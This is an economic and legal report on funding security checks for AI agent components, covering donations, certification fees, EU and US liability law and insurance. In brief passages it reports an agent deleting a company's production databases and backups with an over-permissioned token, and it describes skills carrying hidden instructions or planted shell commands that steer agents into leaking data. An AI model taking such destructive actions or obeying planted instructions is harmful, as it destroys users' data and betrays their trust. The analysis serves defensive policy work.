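Such a charge would make income grow with use rather than with the amount of checking needed. Most of PyPI's 900 new packages a day will have few downloads and bring in almost nothing, but any of them could contain malware. A registry would have to spend some of its income from popular packages on checking unpopular ones, much as Apple uses commissions from games to fund reviews of free apps.

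### Does the money come only after a disaster?

Before 2014, the open-source project OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, although a large share of the world's websites depended on it. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation had gathered $3.9 million in pledges from technology companies for OpenSSL and other neglected projects.

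Something similar happened after Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java library Log4j that became public in December 2021. The flaw let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. OpenSSF cites an estimate that fixing it took around 10% of companies' security effort for a year. Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega two months after the disclosure, and in May 2022 a group of companies pledged over $30 million for a wider security plan.

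But OpenSSF had already raised $10 million in October 2021, two months before Log4Shell, according to Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021). The $12.5 million gift in March 2026 and Project Lightwell in May didn't follow a single disaster on that scale either. Donors and customers seem to have been worried about what AI would soon find, so the fear of a disaster can raise money too.

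Curl is heavily used but hasn't received much donated money. Its support customers pay for some developers to work on it full time. Stenberg wrote in May 2026 that he was "jealous" of projects that had shipped a horrible bug, because some of them then got enough funding to hire several engineers. He expected his team to get through the flood of reports without much new help.

These few cases tentatively suggest that how widely a project is used strongly affects whether it gets money, while alarm affects when the money arrives and how much there is. Funding doesn't necessarily keep growing after the alarm passes. Alpha-Omega started with $5 million in 2022 and granted $5.8 million in 2025, when PyPI alone gained 130,000 packages.

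If agent components follow the same pattern, the most widely used MCP servers and the shared code they are built on could attract grants and paid engineers. Dana's receipt-filer, which has 1,000 users, would get a scan and a login requirement. At the earlier rates, two years of language-model reviews of her skill, including re-checks, would cost $1.45. Donations at the level of Alpha-Omega's could therefore pay for automated checks of every skill, but not for people to review more than a few.

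Donors may also care less about a single skill than about a library like Log4j. Replacing Log4j meant changing software all over the world, while Omar could have his agent write another receipt-filing skill in minutes. Easy replacement makes a broken skill less of a problem, but it doesn't help someone whose passwords a malicious skill has already stolen.

Koi exposed the password-stealing campaign on ClawHub in February 2026, and by the end of May the registry was scanning every new skill. Scanning was cheaper than human review, which would have cost $765,000 for the 25,500 skills then marked suspicious. That is 13% of what Alpha-Omega granted to all its open-source projects in 2025.

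## Can certification paid for by developers cover the market?

In certification, the developer, rather than a donor, pays an assessor to check a component against a published standard. If the component passes, the developer can display a mark for a fixed period, often a year, and then has to pay again. Buyers rely on the mark because repeating the assessment would cost them too much.

If Dana bought a certificate for receipt-filer, Omar could look for the certificate instead of reading her script. He would also need to know what the assessor had examined, because some schemes certify a company, others a product, and others a single version of a product.

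### Existing schemes and their fees

A *SOC 2* report is an accountant's report on how a company protects its customers' data. Corporate customers often ask software suppliers for one. Type I covers the company's controls on one date, and Type II covers whether they worked over several months. Neither examines a particular skill or server. TAC Security, a testing company, adds a Type I report to its cheapest app assessment for $2,700. Type II reports from large accounting firms cost far more.

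Common Criteria is an international standard that governments use when they buy security products. A laboratory evaluates one version of a product in a stated configuration. Laboratories rarely publish prices, but an evaluation commonly costs six figures and takes many months, which rules it out for almost all skills.

Google's scheme is a closer match for agent components because it covers outside developers' apps that read users' Gmail or Drive data. According to Google's *Security Assessment*, these apps need a new assessment every year, and Google sets its level based on the number of users, the type of access and other signs of risk. *Google CASA 2026* (Khalil, 2025) describes two levels: at AL1, the developer runs the tests and a laboratory reviews the evidence without repeating them, while at AL2, the laboratory itself tests the running app. TAC charges $675 to $4,500 for AL1 and $5,400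 for AL2.

Salesforce, which sells business software, reviews add-ons before listing them in its store, AgentExchange. An older fee schedule, Salesforce's *AppExchange Security Review Fees*, lists a price of $999 for the first review and for every resubmission, new version and periodic re-review. There is no charge for free add-ons. Before that, developers paid $2,550 plus $150 a year for the listing, with a limited number of free resubmissions, according to Salesforce's *Security Review and AppExchange Listing Fees*. The change lowered the cost for developers who pass the first review but raised it for those who need three reviews.

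*AIUC-1*, introduced in 2025, is a certification standard for AI agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for them. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, describes a review of code, settings and logs, followed by thousands of prompts designed to make the agent misbehave. The company seeking certification chooses which agent to submit and who audits it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets certified companies show the mark in its public registry.

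The table adds durations from Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works* and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

| Scheme | What it certifies | Fee | Time needed | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type I | A company's controls | $2,700 as an add-on | 2–4 weeks | One date; customers usually expect a new report each year |
| Common Criteria | One version of a product | Commonly six figures | Many months | Usually 5 years |
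| Google, AL1 | One app | $675–$4,500 | 1–3 weeks | 1 year |
| Google, AL2 | One app | $5,400 | 2–4 weeks | 1 year |
| Salesforce | One version of an add-on | $999 (older schedule) | 4–6 weeks | Until Salesforce calls for a re-review |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent | Varies by auditor | 4–10 weeks | 12 months, with tests at least every 3 |

A small component can carry the same fee as a large one. Salesforce's store accepts single agent actions and prompt templates, and Tekunda's *AppExchange Security Review for Agentic Apps* says they face the same review as whole applications. If Dana sold receipt-filer there as one action, she would pay the same $999 as the supplier of a complete accounting system.

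### What Google's fee did to small developers

Google announced its assessment in October 2018. It would include attempts to break into the app, a check that the app deletes data on request, and a review of the developer's plans for handling a breach (Wen, 2018, *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*). Apps that stored data only on the user's device were exempt from the full assessment.

The price was $15,000 to $75,000 or more a year, according to The Register's *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (2019). One small company that made a tool for unsubscribing from mailing lists told The Register it would probably have to shut down. It also complained that Google had approved only two assessors.

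GMass, which makes a bulk-email extension for Gmail, reported that two small services, Context.io and EmailMonkey, had announced they were closing. IFTTT, a popular service for linking apps, was cutting its Gmail features. GMass expected better-known products such as Boomerang and Mixmax to pay. Nobody seems to have counted how many apps left in total.

The developer of GMass had three Gmail apps and paid for a security assessment of one, which he describes in *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit*. On the first day of the planned three-day assessment, the assessor found a critical flaw that could have exposed the app's database, and the developer fixed it that evening. He didn't have the other two apps assessed because they earned nothing. One had 25 active users and eventually lost its full access to Gmail. The other kept running under Google's 100-user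 limit for unverified apps, which Google raised to 200 after he complained.

The fee therefore paid for a useful check of only the app with revenue. A fault in a smaller app affects fewer people, though the app isn't necessarily safer for those who use it.

Google later sorted apps into tiers and let developers scan lower-risk apps themselves for free. It withdrew that option in 2024, according to a message quoted in *Casa verification* (D'Mello, 2024). Another developer in the discussion guessed that Google had been paying a consultancy to review the results. The cheapest alternative at the time cost $540 a year. TAC's lowest price is now $675, less than a twentieth of the original minimum. Part of the saving comes from a shallower check, since the laboratory doesn't test the app in an AL1 assessment.

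Even at the low price, D'Mello had retired several apps that worked with Google Drive by January 2025, because he couldn't justify about $500 a year. Temple (2026), in *CASA Assessment*, faced at least $675 for each of two small apps and expected to recover it by charging users. Some developers may have given up without learning that the price had fallen. In March 2026, loknload (2026) still believed an assessment cost over $10,000 and called that "just not feasible" for a small app.

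The fee gives developers a reason to ask for less access, because it applies only to apps with broad access. Another developer suggested that Temple avoid it this way. If receipt-filer could work with one folder instead of a whole Drive, Dana would save $675 and Omar's other files would be safer. But developers can also look for a way around the rule. One reader of GMass's blog was rebuilding an extension to copy data from the Gmail web page instead of using the access route that triggers the assessment, which would have given users no extra protection.

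### How many users does a fee require?

The break-even calculation is short:

users needed = yearly fee ÷ yearly income per user

A component that earns $2 per user needs 2,500 users to pay a $5,000 fee, before its developer has covered any other cost.

| Yearly fee | Users needed at $2 each | Users needed at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| $675 (Google's AL1, lowest price) | 338 | 68 |
| $5,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
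| $5,400 (Google's AL2) | 2,700 | 540 |
| $15,000 (Google's original minimum) | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| $75,000 (top of Google's original range) | 37,500 | 7,500 |

ClawHub's skills are free, and a free component earns nothing to cover a certification fee, however many people use it. Even if each download were a customer paying $2 a year, the median listing, with 515 downloads, would earn $1,030. That would cover the $675 fee but only about a fifth of the $5,000 one.

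A developer who can afford a voluntary certificate still has little reason to buy it unless it earns back its price. If Dana has 1,000 users at $2 each, a $5,000 certificate has to bring in $5,000 that she wouldn't otherwise earn. To get that from her existing users, she would have to raise her price to $7 without losing any of them. If a platform makes the certificate compulsory, she must pay or leave, so she compares the fee with everything she earns there. Google could insist on certification because developers had no other approved way to read people's Gmail, whereas Dana can publish a skill almost anywhere.

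Voluntary schemes have so far reached few products. In May 2026, the App Defense Alliance, the industry group behind Google's standard, opened its first public directory of certified mobile apps with 45 listed, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026). The mobile app stores hold millions of products. The directory may grow, and the Alliance is developing an assessment for AI.

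A store could waive the fee for free components, as Salesforce does, but a registry where everything is free has no paying developers to cover the cost. Assessing all of ClawHub's 68,000 listings at $675 each would cost $45.9 million a year, nearly eight times what Alpha-Omega granted to open-source projects in 2025.

A cheaper compromise, modeled on Google's 100-user limit, is to leave components unassessed until enough people depend on them. In the earlier example, a receipt skill caused an expected loss of $5 per user. A $675 assessment that caught every fault would be worth its cost once the skill had more than 135 users, so a threshold near 100 is sensible in that case. But an attacker could publish 50 skills and collect 100 victims with each. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to all of a publisher's skills combined, and the registry would need to know when several accounts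 belonged to the same person.

### Website seals that attracted the wrong sites

A certificate helps buyers only if good products are more likely to have one than bad ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on seals that websites displayed as a sign that visitors could trust them. Among about half a million popular sites, Edelman compared those certified by TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, with the rest.

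He measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail sent to that address. It also installed sites' downloadable programs on a test machine and looked for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

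TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. An untrustworthy site therefore had a lot to gain from the seal and little reason to fear losing it.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that all the others had to change something first. This doesn't contradict Edelman's numbers, because TRUSTe's rules dealt mostly with privacy policies. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week and still comply. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were relying on a check that TRUSTe hadn't made.

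BBBOnLine, a stricter certifier, did better. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though the difference from uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant. Its detailed evaluations created a backlog, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman was writing. It then closed the program to new applicants.

An agent marketplace could easily repeat TRUSTe's mistake by selling a mark to any publisher with a verified name and a complete privacy policy. Omar would probably read the mark as "safe to install", so password thieves would have good reason to buy it. The fee would at least make bulk attacks expensive. An agent could have written the 335 skills in the ClawHub campaign for under $1,300, but certifying them at $675 each would have cost $226,000. A thief who needed only one convincing skill could still afford the mark, so the assessor would have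 to check whether each skill steals passwords.

### Auditors who don't depend on the client

Edelman observed sites that had chosen whether to apply, so his study can't show how much a better-designed scheme would help. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that comes closer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have to hire a private auditor every year. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

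The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, without telling auditors which ones. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which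 mattered most.

Google's scheme shares a weakness with the old system in Gujarat, because developers choose and pay their assessors. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* encourages developers to approach several. TAC, one of the assessors, advertises a "100% success rate", and in 2019 another assessor told GMass's developer that nobody had failed so far. Developers can fix a fault and try again, so a perfect pass rate isn't evidence of false reports. But a buyer can't tell from it whether the assessor is thorough or lenient.

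GMass's developer argued in 2019 that Google should pay the assessors, partly to provide some checks and balances. A marketplace could get much the same independence without paying the whole cost by collecting the fee from each developer, assigning a laboratory at random, and paying a second laboratory to repeat one assessment in five.

This would raise the fee. Auditors in the experiment received nearly 1.9 times the usual price. If a $675 assessment went up by the same factor, and the repeats added a fifth, it would cost about $1,520. A developer earning $2 per user would then need 760 users to cover the fee, instead of 338.

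Security findings are also harder to compare than pollution readings. The two specialists on Li's team often disagreed about the same code, so an honest assessor could lose pay over a difference of judgement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever pays for the audit secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. A marketplace could hide known faults in some of the skills it sends to laboratories. It would then have to act on the results, including by removing components its customers like.

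### Why certificates go stale

Even an honest assessor can vouch only for the version it reviewed. Suppose Dana releases a new version of receipt-filer every week. Salesforce's review takes four to six weeks, so approval for version 1 would arrive when version 5, 6 or 7 was current. Reviewing all 52 versions released in a year at $999 each would cost about $52,000, and she would need about 26,000 users at $2 each to cover that.

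For a product with weekly releases, a yearly certificate for the whole product is much cheaper than assessing every version, but it leaves 51 of the 52 versions unassessed. Google requires a complete retest every year even if the app hasn't changed, but this doesn't cover changes made between tests. Under AIUC-1, tests take place every three months, so about 12 weekly versions would come out between tests.

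Most skills change less often than that. On ClawHub, 43% of skills had a new version within six months. If that rate continued, about two-thirds would have a new version before a 12-month certificate expired.

Certifiers can try to limit re-assessment to the changes that matter. Salesforce lets later versions inherit an earlier approval to some extent, and it advises against submitting small patches because their approval carries over less. Google reviews changes in access, so if an approved app asks for a new kind of restricted data, users see a warning until Google approves the request.

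A rule that required reassessment only when a component needed new access would work for some components. If a new version of Dana's skill needed access to Omar's email for the first time, it would have to be assessed again, while a corrected date format would not. But many agents have access to email, files and a shell before the user installs anything. Dana could add the sentence telling the agent to send receipts to an archive address, and the skill would need no new permission.

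### Certifying the publisher or the release process

One way to keep up with frequent updates is to certify the publisher, so that a single fee covers everything it releases. If a company with 50 MCP servers paid $5,000, it would spend $100 per server, however often it updated them. Dana would pay the same $5,000 for one skill, so the savings would go mainly to large suppliers.

An assessor who certifies publishers can check that a second person reads each change, that staff accounts are hard to steal, and that somebody answers security reports. Those practices prevent many mistakes, but they don't show whether the current version contains one. For example, the Roku skill with poorly disclosed Telegram commands came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. A company can also change owners after it is certified. Certifying publishers may still be the most useful kind of certification for remote servers,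 because outsiders can't see which version is running and so depend on how carefully the operator controls changes.

Another option is to certify the build process, the automated steps that turn source files into a release. An industry framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well those steps resist tampering. The build system signs a record of the source it used, and the host program can refuse any release without a valid record. This protects every version at very little extra cost. It would stop a thief who had Dana's upload password and tried to publish a different script. It would not stop Dana from publishing a harmful sentence she wrote herself, because the record would be valid.

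A certificate for the release process would be more valuable if it also required checks of the content. A marketplace could certify Dana on the condition that a language model reviewed every version and a person examined any version that requested more access or sent data somewhere new. With 52 versions at 20 cents each and four one-hour human reviews, this would cost about $250 a year, compared with $52,000 for a Salesforce-style review of each version. How well it worked would depend on the language model flagging the four versions that need human review, including one whose author describes it as a spelling correction. Dana could cover the $250 by charging 126 users $2 each, but if receipt-filer stayed free, somebody else would have to pay.

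## Can liability and insurance make someone pay?

If neither the users nor the developer will pay for a check, the law can make someone liable for the harm a component causes. That party then has a reason to pay for checks that prevent losses, and it can insure itself against the losses that remain. This works well when the liable party is easy to find and has money, but many publishers of agent components are hard to find and have little money.

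### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party will then pay for prevention as long as it costs less than the losses it avoids.

For agent components, the cheapest avoider depends on the fault.

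| Fault | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in Dana's script | Developer | Dana knows the code and can fix it for everyone |
| A password stealer uploaded by a stranger | Marketplace | One 20-cent review protects every user |
| A shell command hidden in a receipt | Agent maker | One change to how the agent runs commands protects every skill |
| A sound skill that can read far more files than it needs | Company that deploys the agent | An administrator limits it to one folder |

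The third row has some experimental support, since Li and colleagues stopped most planted commands by replacing the agent's shell. Getting the developers of the 200 tested skills to fix each one separately would have cost far more.

A law that always held the developer liable would be easy to apply, but it would give agent makers no reason to fix their shells. Holding liable whoever could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost would create better incentives, but courts would have to work out which component caused each loss and who could have stopped it. For a $100 loss, that costs more than the loss.

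### Developers who can't pay

The main weakness of liability is that someone who can't pay for all the harm they cause will take too little care, because the law can't take more than they have. The economist Steven Shavell described this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

In the earlier example, receipt-filer had a one-in-20 chance of a fault that would cost each of 1,000 users $100, or $100,000 in total. If Dana had to pay all of it, her expected bill would be $5,000, and she would buy the $2,000 audit. But if she has only $10,000, her expected bill is a twentieth of that, or $500, and she will skip the audit. Liability gives her enough reason to buy it only if she has more than $40,000 to lose.

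Anonymity has the same effect on rich developers. If victims have a one-in-ten chance of finding the publisher, the expected bill falls from $5,000 to $500. A company can also limit how much victims can collect by publishing its riskier components through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

Dana won't buy insurance voluntarily either. A policy that covered the full $100,000 would cost at least $5,000, and it would save her only the $500 she expects to pay without it. Lawmakers could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell showed that this improves safety only if insurers can observe how careful their clients are and charge accordingly. If they can't, compulsory insurance can make developers less careful, because the insurer now covers the $10,000 they would have lost.

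A marketplace could instead require a refundable deposit for each skill. At $100 per skill, the attackers in the ClawHub campaign would have had to deposit $33,500 for their 335 skills, and would have lost it when the registry removed the skills. An honest developer would lose only the interest. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes a related system for AI agents that can easily take on new identities. Insurers put up the deposit for an agent and charge it a premium. Either system needs someone to decide disputed cases, since scanners flag many harmless skills.

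### What the new European law covers

The most important new law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. Software counts as a product, and free products can be covered too if somebody supplies them as part of a business.

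The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive doesn't apply to Dana if she gives receipt-filer away as a hobby under an open-source licence, but it does if she sells it or makes users hand over personal data that she uses for advertising. A company that builds her free skill into a commercial product becomes liable for the skill's defects, according to the recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an earlier print of the same law.

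Skills made only of prose are a harder case. The recitals say that information, such as e-books or "the mere source code of software", is not a product. A developer could argue that a prose-only skill is a document, and a victim could answer that the agent executes it. No court has decided this yet.

The types of harm the directive covers may matter more than who is liable. Suppose a defective commercial version of receipt-filer harms Omar, who uses his computer at home and at work.

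| What happens | Can Omar claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes family photos that he hadn't backed up | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
| It deletes his clients' accounts | No, because he uses the data professionally |
| It sends his receipts to a stranger | No, though data-protection law may help |
| A thief uses a leaked password to empty his bank account | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |

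The password theft on ClawHub would therefore fall mostly outside the directive, even if the thieves gave their names. Companies can't claim, because the directive compensates only individuals, so Omar's accounting firm would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law.

For the harms the directive covers, a manufacturer can't escape liability through its terms of use, so a notice saying users install the skill at their own risk has no effect on a claim. The manufacturer also stays responsible for the updates it releases, and for failing to release updates needed for safety. If an attacker exploits a defect with a poisoned receipt, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

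One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Better automated checks probably make this defence harder to use, because a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a fault was undiscoverable if a 20-cent review would have found it.

### When is the agent maker or the marketplace liable?

An agent maker is liable for a third-party component if it integrates the component or consents to its integration. But under the recitals, a maker doesn't consent merely by making integration technically possible, recommending certain brands, or failing to prohibit a component. Anthropic would share responsibility for receipt-filer if it supplied the skill as part of Claude, but probably not if Claude only let Omar install it. A "Verified" label falls between these cases, and courts will have to decide how much it counts.

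Marketplaces have more ways out. A platform that only connects traders with consumers becomes liable only if both of these are true:

- It presents the product in a way that would make an average consumer think the platform, or somebody under its control, supplies it.
- It fails to name a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

The second condition gives a store good reason to verify publishers, which is cheap, but little reason to check what they publish.

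A skill first marketed before 9 December also stays under the old law until a substantial modification makes it count as a new product. An update can be substantial enough to do this, but one that only corrects a date format wouldn't be.

Not all national laws are ready. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that three of the 27 member states had finished putting the directive into national law and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Denmark plans to keep a rule that requires distributors to prove they didn't make the product dangerous. If that rule survives, it would put more pressure on marketplaces there than the directive does.

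### Two other European laws

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of digital products before anything goes wrong. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first warning and 72 hours for a full notification. Most other duties begin in December 2027. One of them bears directly on who pays for checks, because it requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the third-party components they build in, even free ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

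Here too, the law covers open-source software only if somebody supplies it commercially, as the European Commission explains. Selling the software and offering a paid enterprise edition both count as commercial, according to *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, Open Source For You's summary of the Commission's guidance. Foundations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use may have lighter duties as "stewards". The law also mostly excludes stand-alone online services, probably including many remote MCP servers.

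The AI Act is narrower than either. Its Article 25 requires the provider of a *high-risk* AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies its tools or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to follow the law. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirement doesn't apply to suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence. A recruitment company could therefore use Dana's free skill without an agreement, but it would remain responsible for the finished system.

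In July 2026, the European Union also postponed these rules. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as recruitment tools, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

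### The United States

No federal statute sets out who is liable for a harmful agent component. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot go ahead, which suggests that at least some courts will treat AI applications as products.

Omar would still face two obstacles. Many states don't allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial losses, and leave such losses to contract law. The contract usually favours the supplier, since common open-source licences provide software "as is". Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that AI providers also often disclaim indirect losses, which leaves users uncompensated.

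Suing the store is hard too. The plaintiffs in *Diep v. Apple* (2024) had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app from the App Store. A federal appeals court held that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, barred most of their claims. A lawsuit against ClawHub over a skill that steals from wallets would raise much the same question.

Courts have sometimes been tougher on stores that sell physical goods. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California court held that Amazon could be liable for an exploding laptop battery supplied by a third party. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 2021 in a case about a remote control. Amazon handled payment and delivery in both cases, whereas a registry of free skills handles no payment.

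*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends changing US law to impose liability without fault for some AI harms and to make insurance compulsory for some uses. These changes would deal with developers who can't pay for the harm they cause, provided that insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones.

### Minimum duties for marketplaces

A government could also set rules for marketplaces without making them pay for every loss. Bouzoukas proposes six duties: verify publishers, disclose what access each extension has, restrict risky actions by default, give users readable activity records, keep a working kill switch, and remove abusive extensions within a stated time while notifying the people affected. He also wants marketplaces to publish how long they typically take to disable and remove a malicious extension.

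The US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce such duties, and public agencies could demand them when buying agents. None of the six duties requires anyone to read a skill's contents, so their cost depends less on the number of versions than the cost of reviews does.

Removing a malicious skill quickly can prevent large losses. Suppose 50 people a day install one, and each loses $300 worth of time replacing passwords. A marketplace that removes it after one day instead of ten prevents 450 installs and $135,000 in losses. Removal doesn't help the first 50 people, because stealing passwords takes only seconds, but a prompt warning would let them change their passwords before the thief uses them.

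Records would also make it easier to hold someone liable. At present Omar may not be able to tell which of his components leaked a file, so he can't prove a claim against anyone. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product that lacks logging required by law is presumed defective, so a legal duty to keep records would help victims even when a company ignored it.

Marketplaces can't easily perform all these duties alone. ClawHub knows who downloaded receipt-filer, but the agent on Omar's computer runs it. To answer Bouzoukas's question of what an extension changed or sent, the agent maker would have to keep the record, and either Omar would have to share it or the marketplace would have to collect a lot of private information.

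### What insurers cover in 2026

Over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in conventional policies that weren't written for them. Rosanes reports this figure in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, citing *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policies don't explicitly include or exclude AI. AIUC sells specialist cover, so it benefits if existing policies look inadequate.

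Insurers have begun to close these gaps, often by excluding the risk. A standard form introduced in January 2026 lets US insurers write general liability policies that exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI. According to the insurance broker Assured (2026), QBE and Beazley have put lower limits on some AI losses in their cyber policies, including regulatory fines and the theft of access to AI systems. Other insurers, such as CFC, now state explicitly that they cover some AI losses.

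Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a loss can end up covered by none of them. That could happen after an incident like the one at PocketOS in April 2026, when a coding agent used an access token with too many permissions to delete the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds (Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*). Nobody had attacked the company, so a cyber policy that pays only for attacks wouldn't cover the loss. A liability policy might not either, because the company's first loss was its own data.

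A few insurers sell policies written for AI. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC offers a standard, an independent audit and a policy whose price depends on the audit. Armilla, a Canadian firm, writes policies backed by the Lloyd's of London market. The anonymous website agentinsured-eu reports that Armilla's limit is $25 million and that AIUC's first policy based on its standard went to the voice company ElevenLabs in February 2026. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured companies for years against AI that performs worse than promised. Its subsidiary HSB launched a liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026.

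| Insurance | Who is insured | Limit | Check before cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Companies that sell or use agents | Set in each contract | Audit that tries to make the agent fail, leak data or act dangerously |
| Armilla | Organizations that sell or use AI | Up to $25 million | Technical evaluation; no medical diagnosis or mental health systems |
| Munich Re's performance cover | Companies that sell or rely on AI | Set in each contract | Review of the AI system's performance |
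| Cyber policies | Companies of most kinds | Set in each contract, with lower limits for some AI losses | Usually a questionnaire, sometimes a scan from outside |

All of these policies are designed for organizations, not for someone like Dana who publishes a free skill. The checks apply only to the agent as it was on the day of the evaluation. If an insured company's staff install 20 new skills the following week, the insurer is covering an agent that nobody has tested with them.

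### Why a $50 component can't carry its own policy

A premium has to cover expected claims, the cost of running the policy, and a share for commission, tax and profit:

premium = (chance of a loss × average loss + fixed cost) ÷ (1 − share for commission, tax and profit)

Suppose Dana sells a year's use of receipt-filer for $50, and an accounting firm wants to insure that one skill. Nobody has published reliable loss rates for agent components, so all the figures here are assumed. The chance of a loss is one in 1,000 a year, the average loss is $20,000, the policy costs $100 to issue and administer, and 30% of the premium goes to commission, tax and profit.

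premium = ($20 + $100) ÷ 0.7 = $171

The insurance costs more than three times as much as the skill, and most of the premium covers paperwork. Even if the skill were perfectly safe, the premium would be $143. If the insurer also paid for an hour of human review, the premium would be $257.

A firm pays less per component if it insures its whole agent. With 20 such components in one policy, expected claims rise to $400 but the fixed cost stays at $100, so the premium is $714, or about $36 per component. This is probably one reason insurers sell policies for whole businesses or agents.

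Automation could lower the fixed cost. Xu and colleagues propose using records of what the agent does to price the risk of each task. If that cut the fixed cost from $100 to $1, the premium for receipt-filer alone would fall to $30. This is still 60% of the skill's price, but a firm might pay it.

Insurers could also solve part of the free-riding problem. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to insure AI's results to become a scarce and valuable service, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Suppose a $60 review halves the chance of a loss, saving $10 a year on each policy. One firm wouldn't buy it, but an insurer with more than six clients using receipt-filer would, and with 1,000 clients it would save $10,000 a year. But if Dana fixes the fault, every other insurer's clients benefit too, so an insurer with few clients would rather wait for a larger one to pay.

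### A thousand policies with one component in common

An insurer that sells 1,000 of these policies expects one $20,000 claim a year. It can afford to sell them only if the losses arrive separately.

If the claims are independent, the insurer will receive more than five in only about one year in 1,700, so it can keep $100,000 in reserve and be almost certain of paying every claim.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use receipt-filer, and the one-in-1,000 risk is a harmful update that reaches all of them. The insurer's expected loss is still $20,000 a year, but it pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and owes $20 million in the other.

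The insurer needs enough money to pay in that year. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, the reserve adds $8 to the cost of each policy in the first case and $1,600 in the second. With the same 30% share, the premium rises from $183 to $2,457, although each firm's expected loss is the same. A large insurer would pay less for the reserve because the same capital can back unrelated risks such as house fires, but only until the shared losses become a large part of its business.

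A cheaper option for the insurer is to cap its total payout for any one component. With a $1 million cap, each firm would pay a premium of about $259 but get only $1,000 towards a $20,000 loss, so few firms would want the policy.

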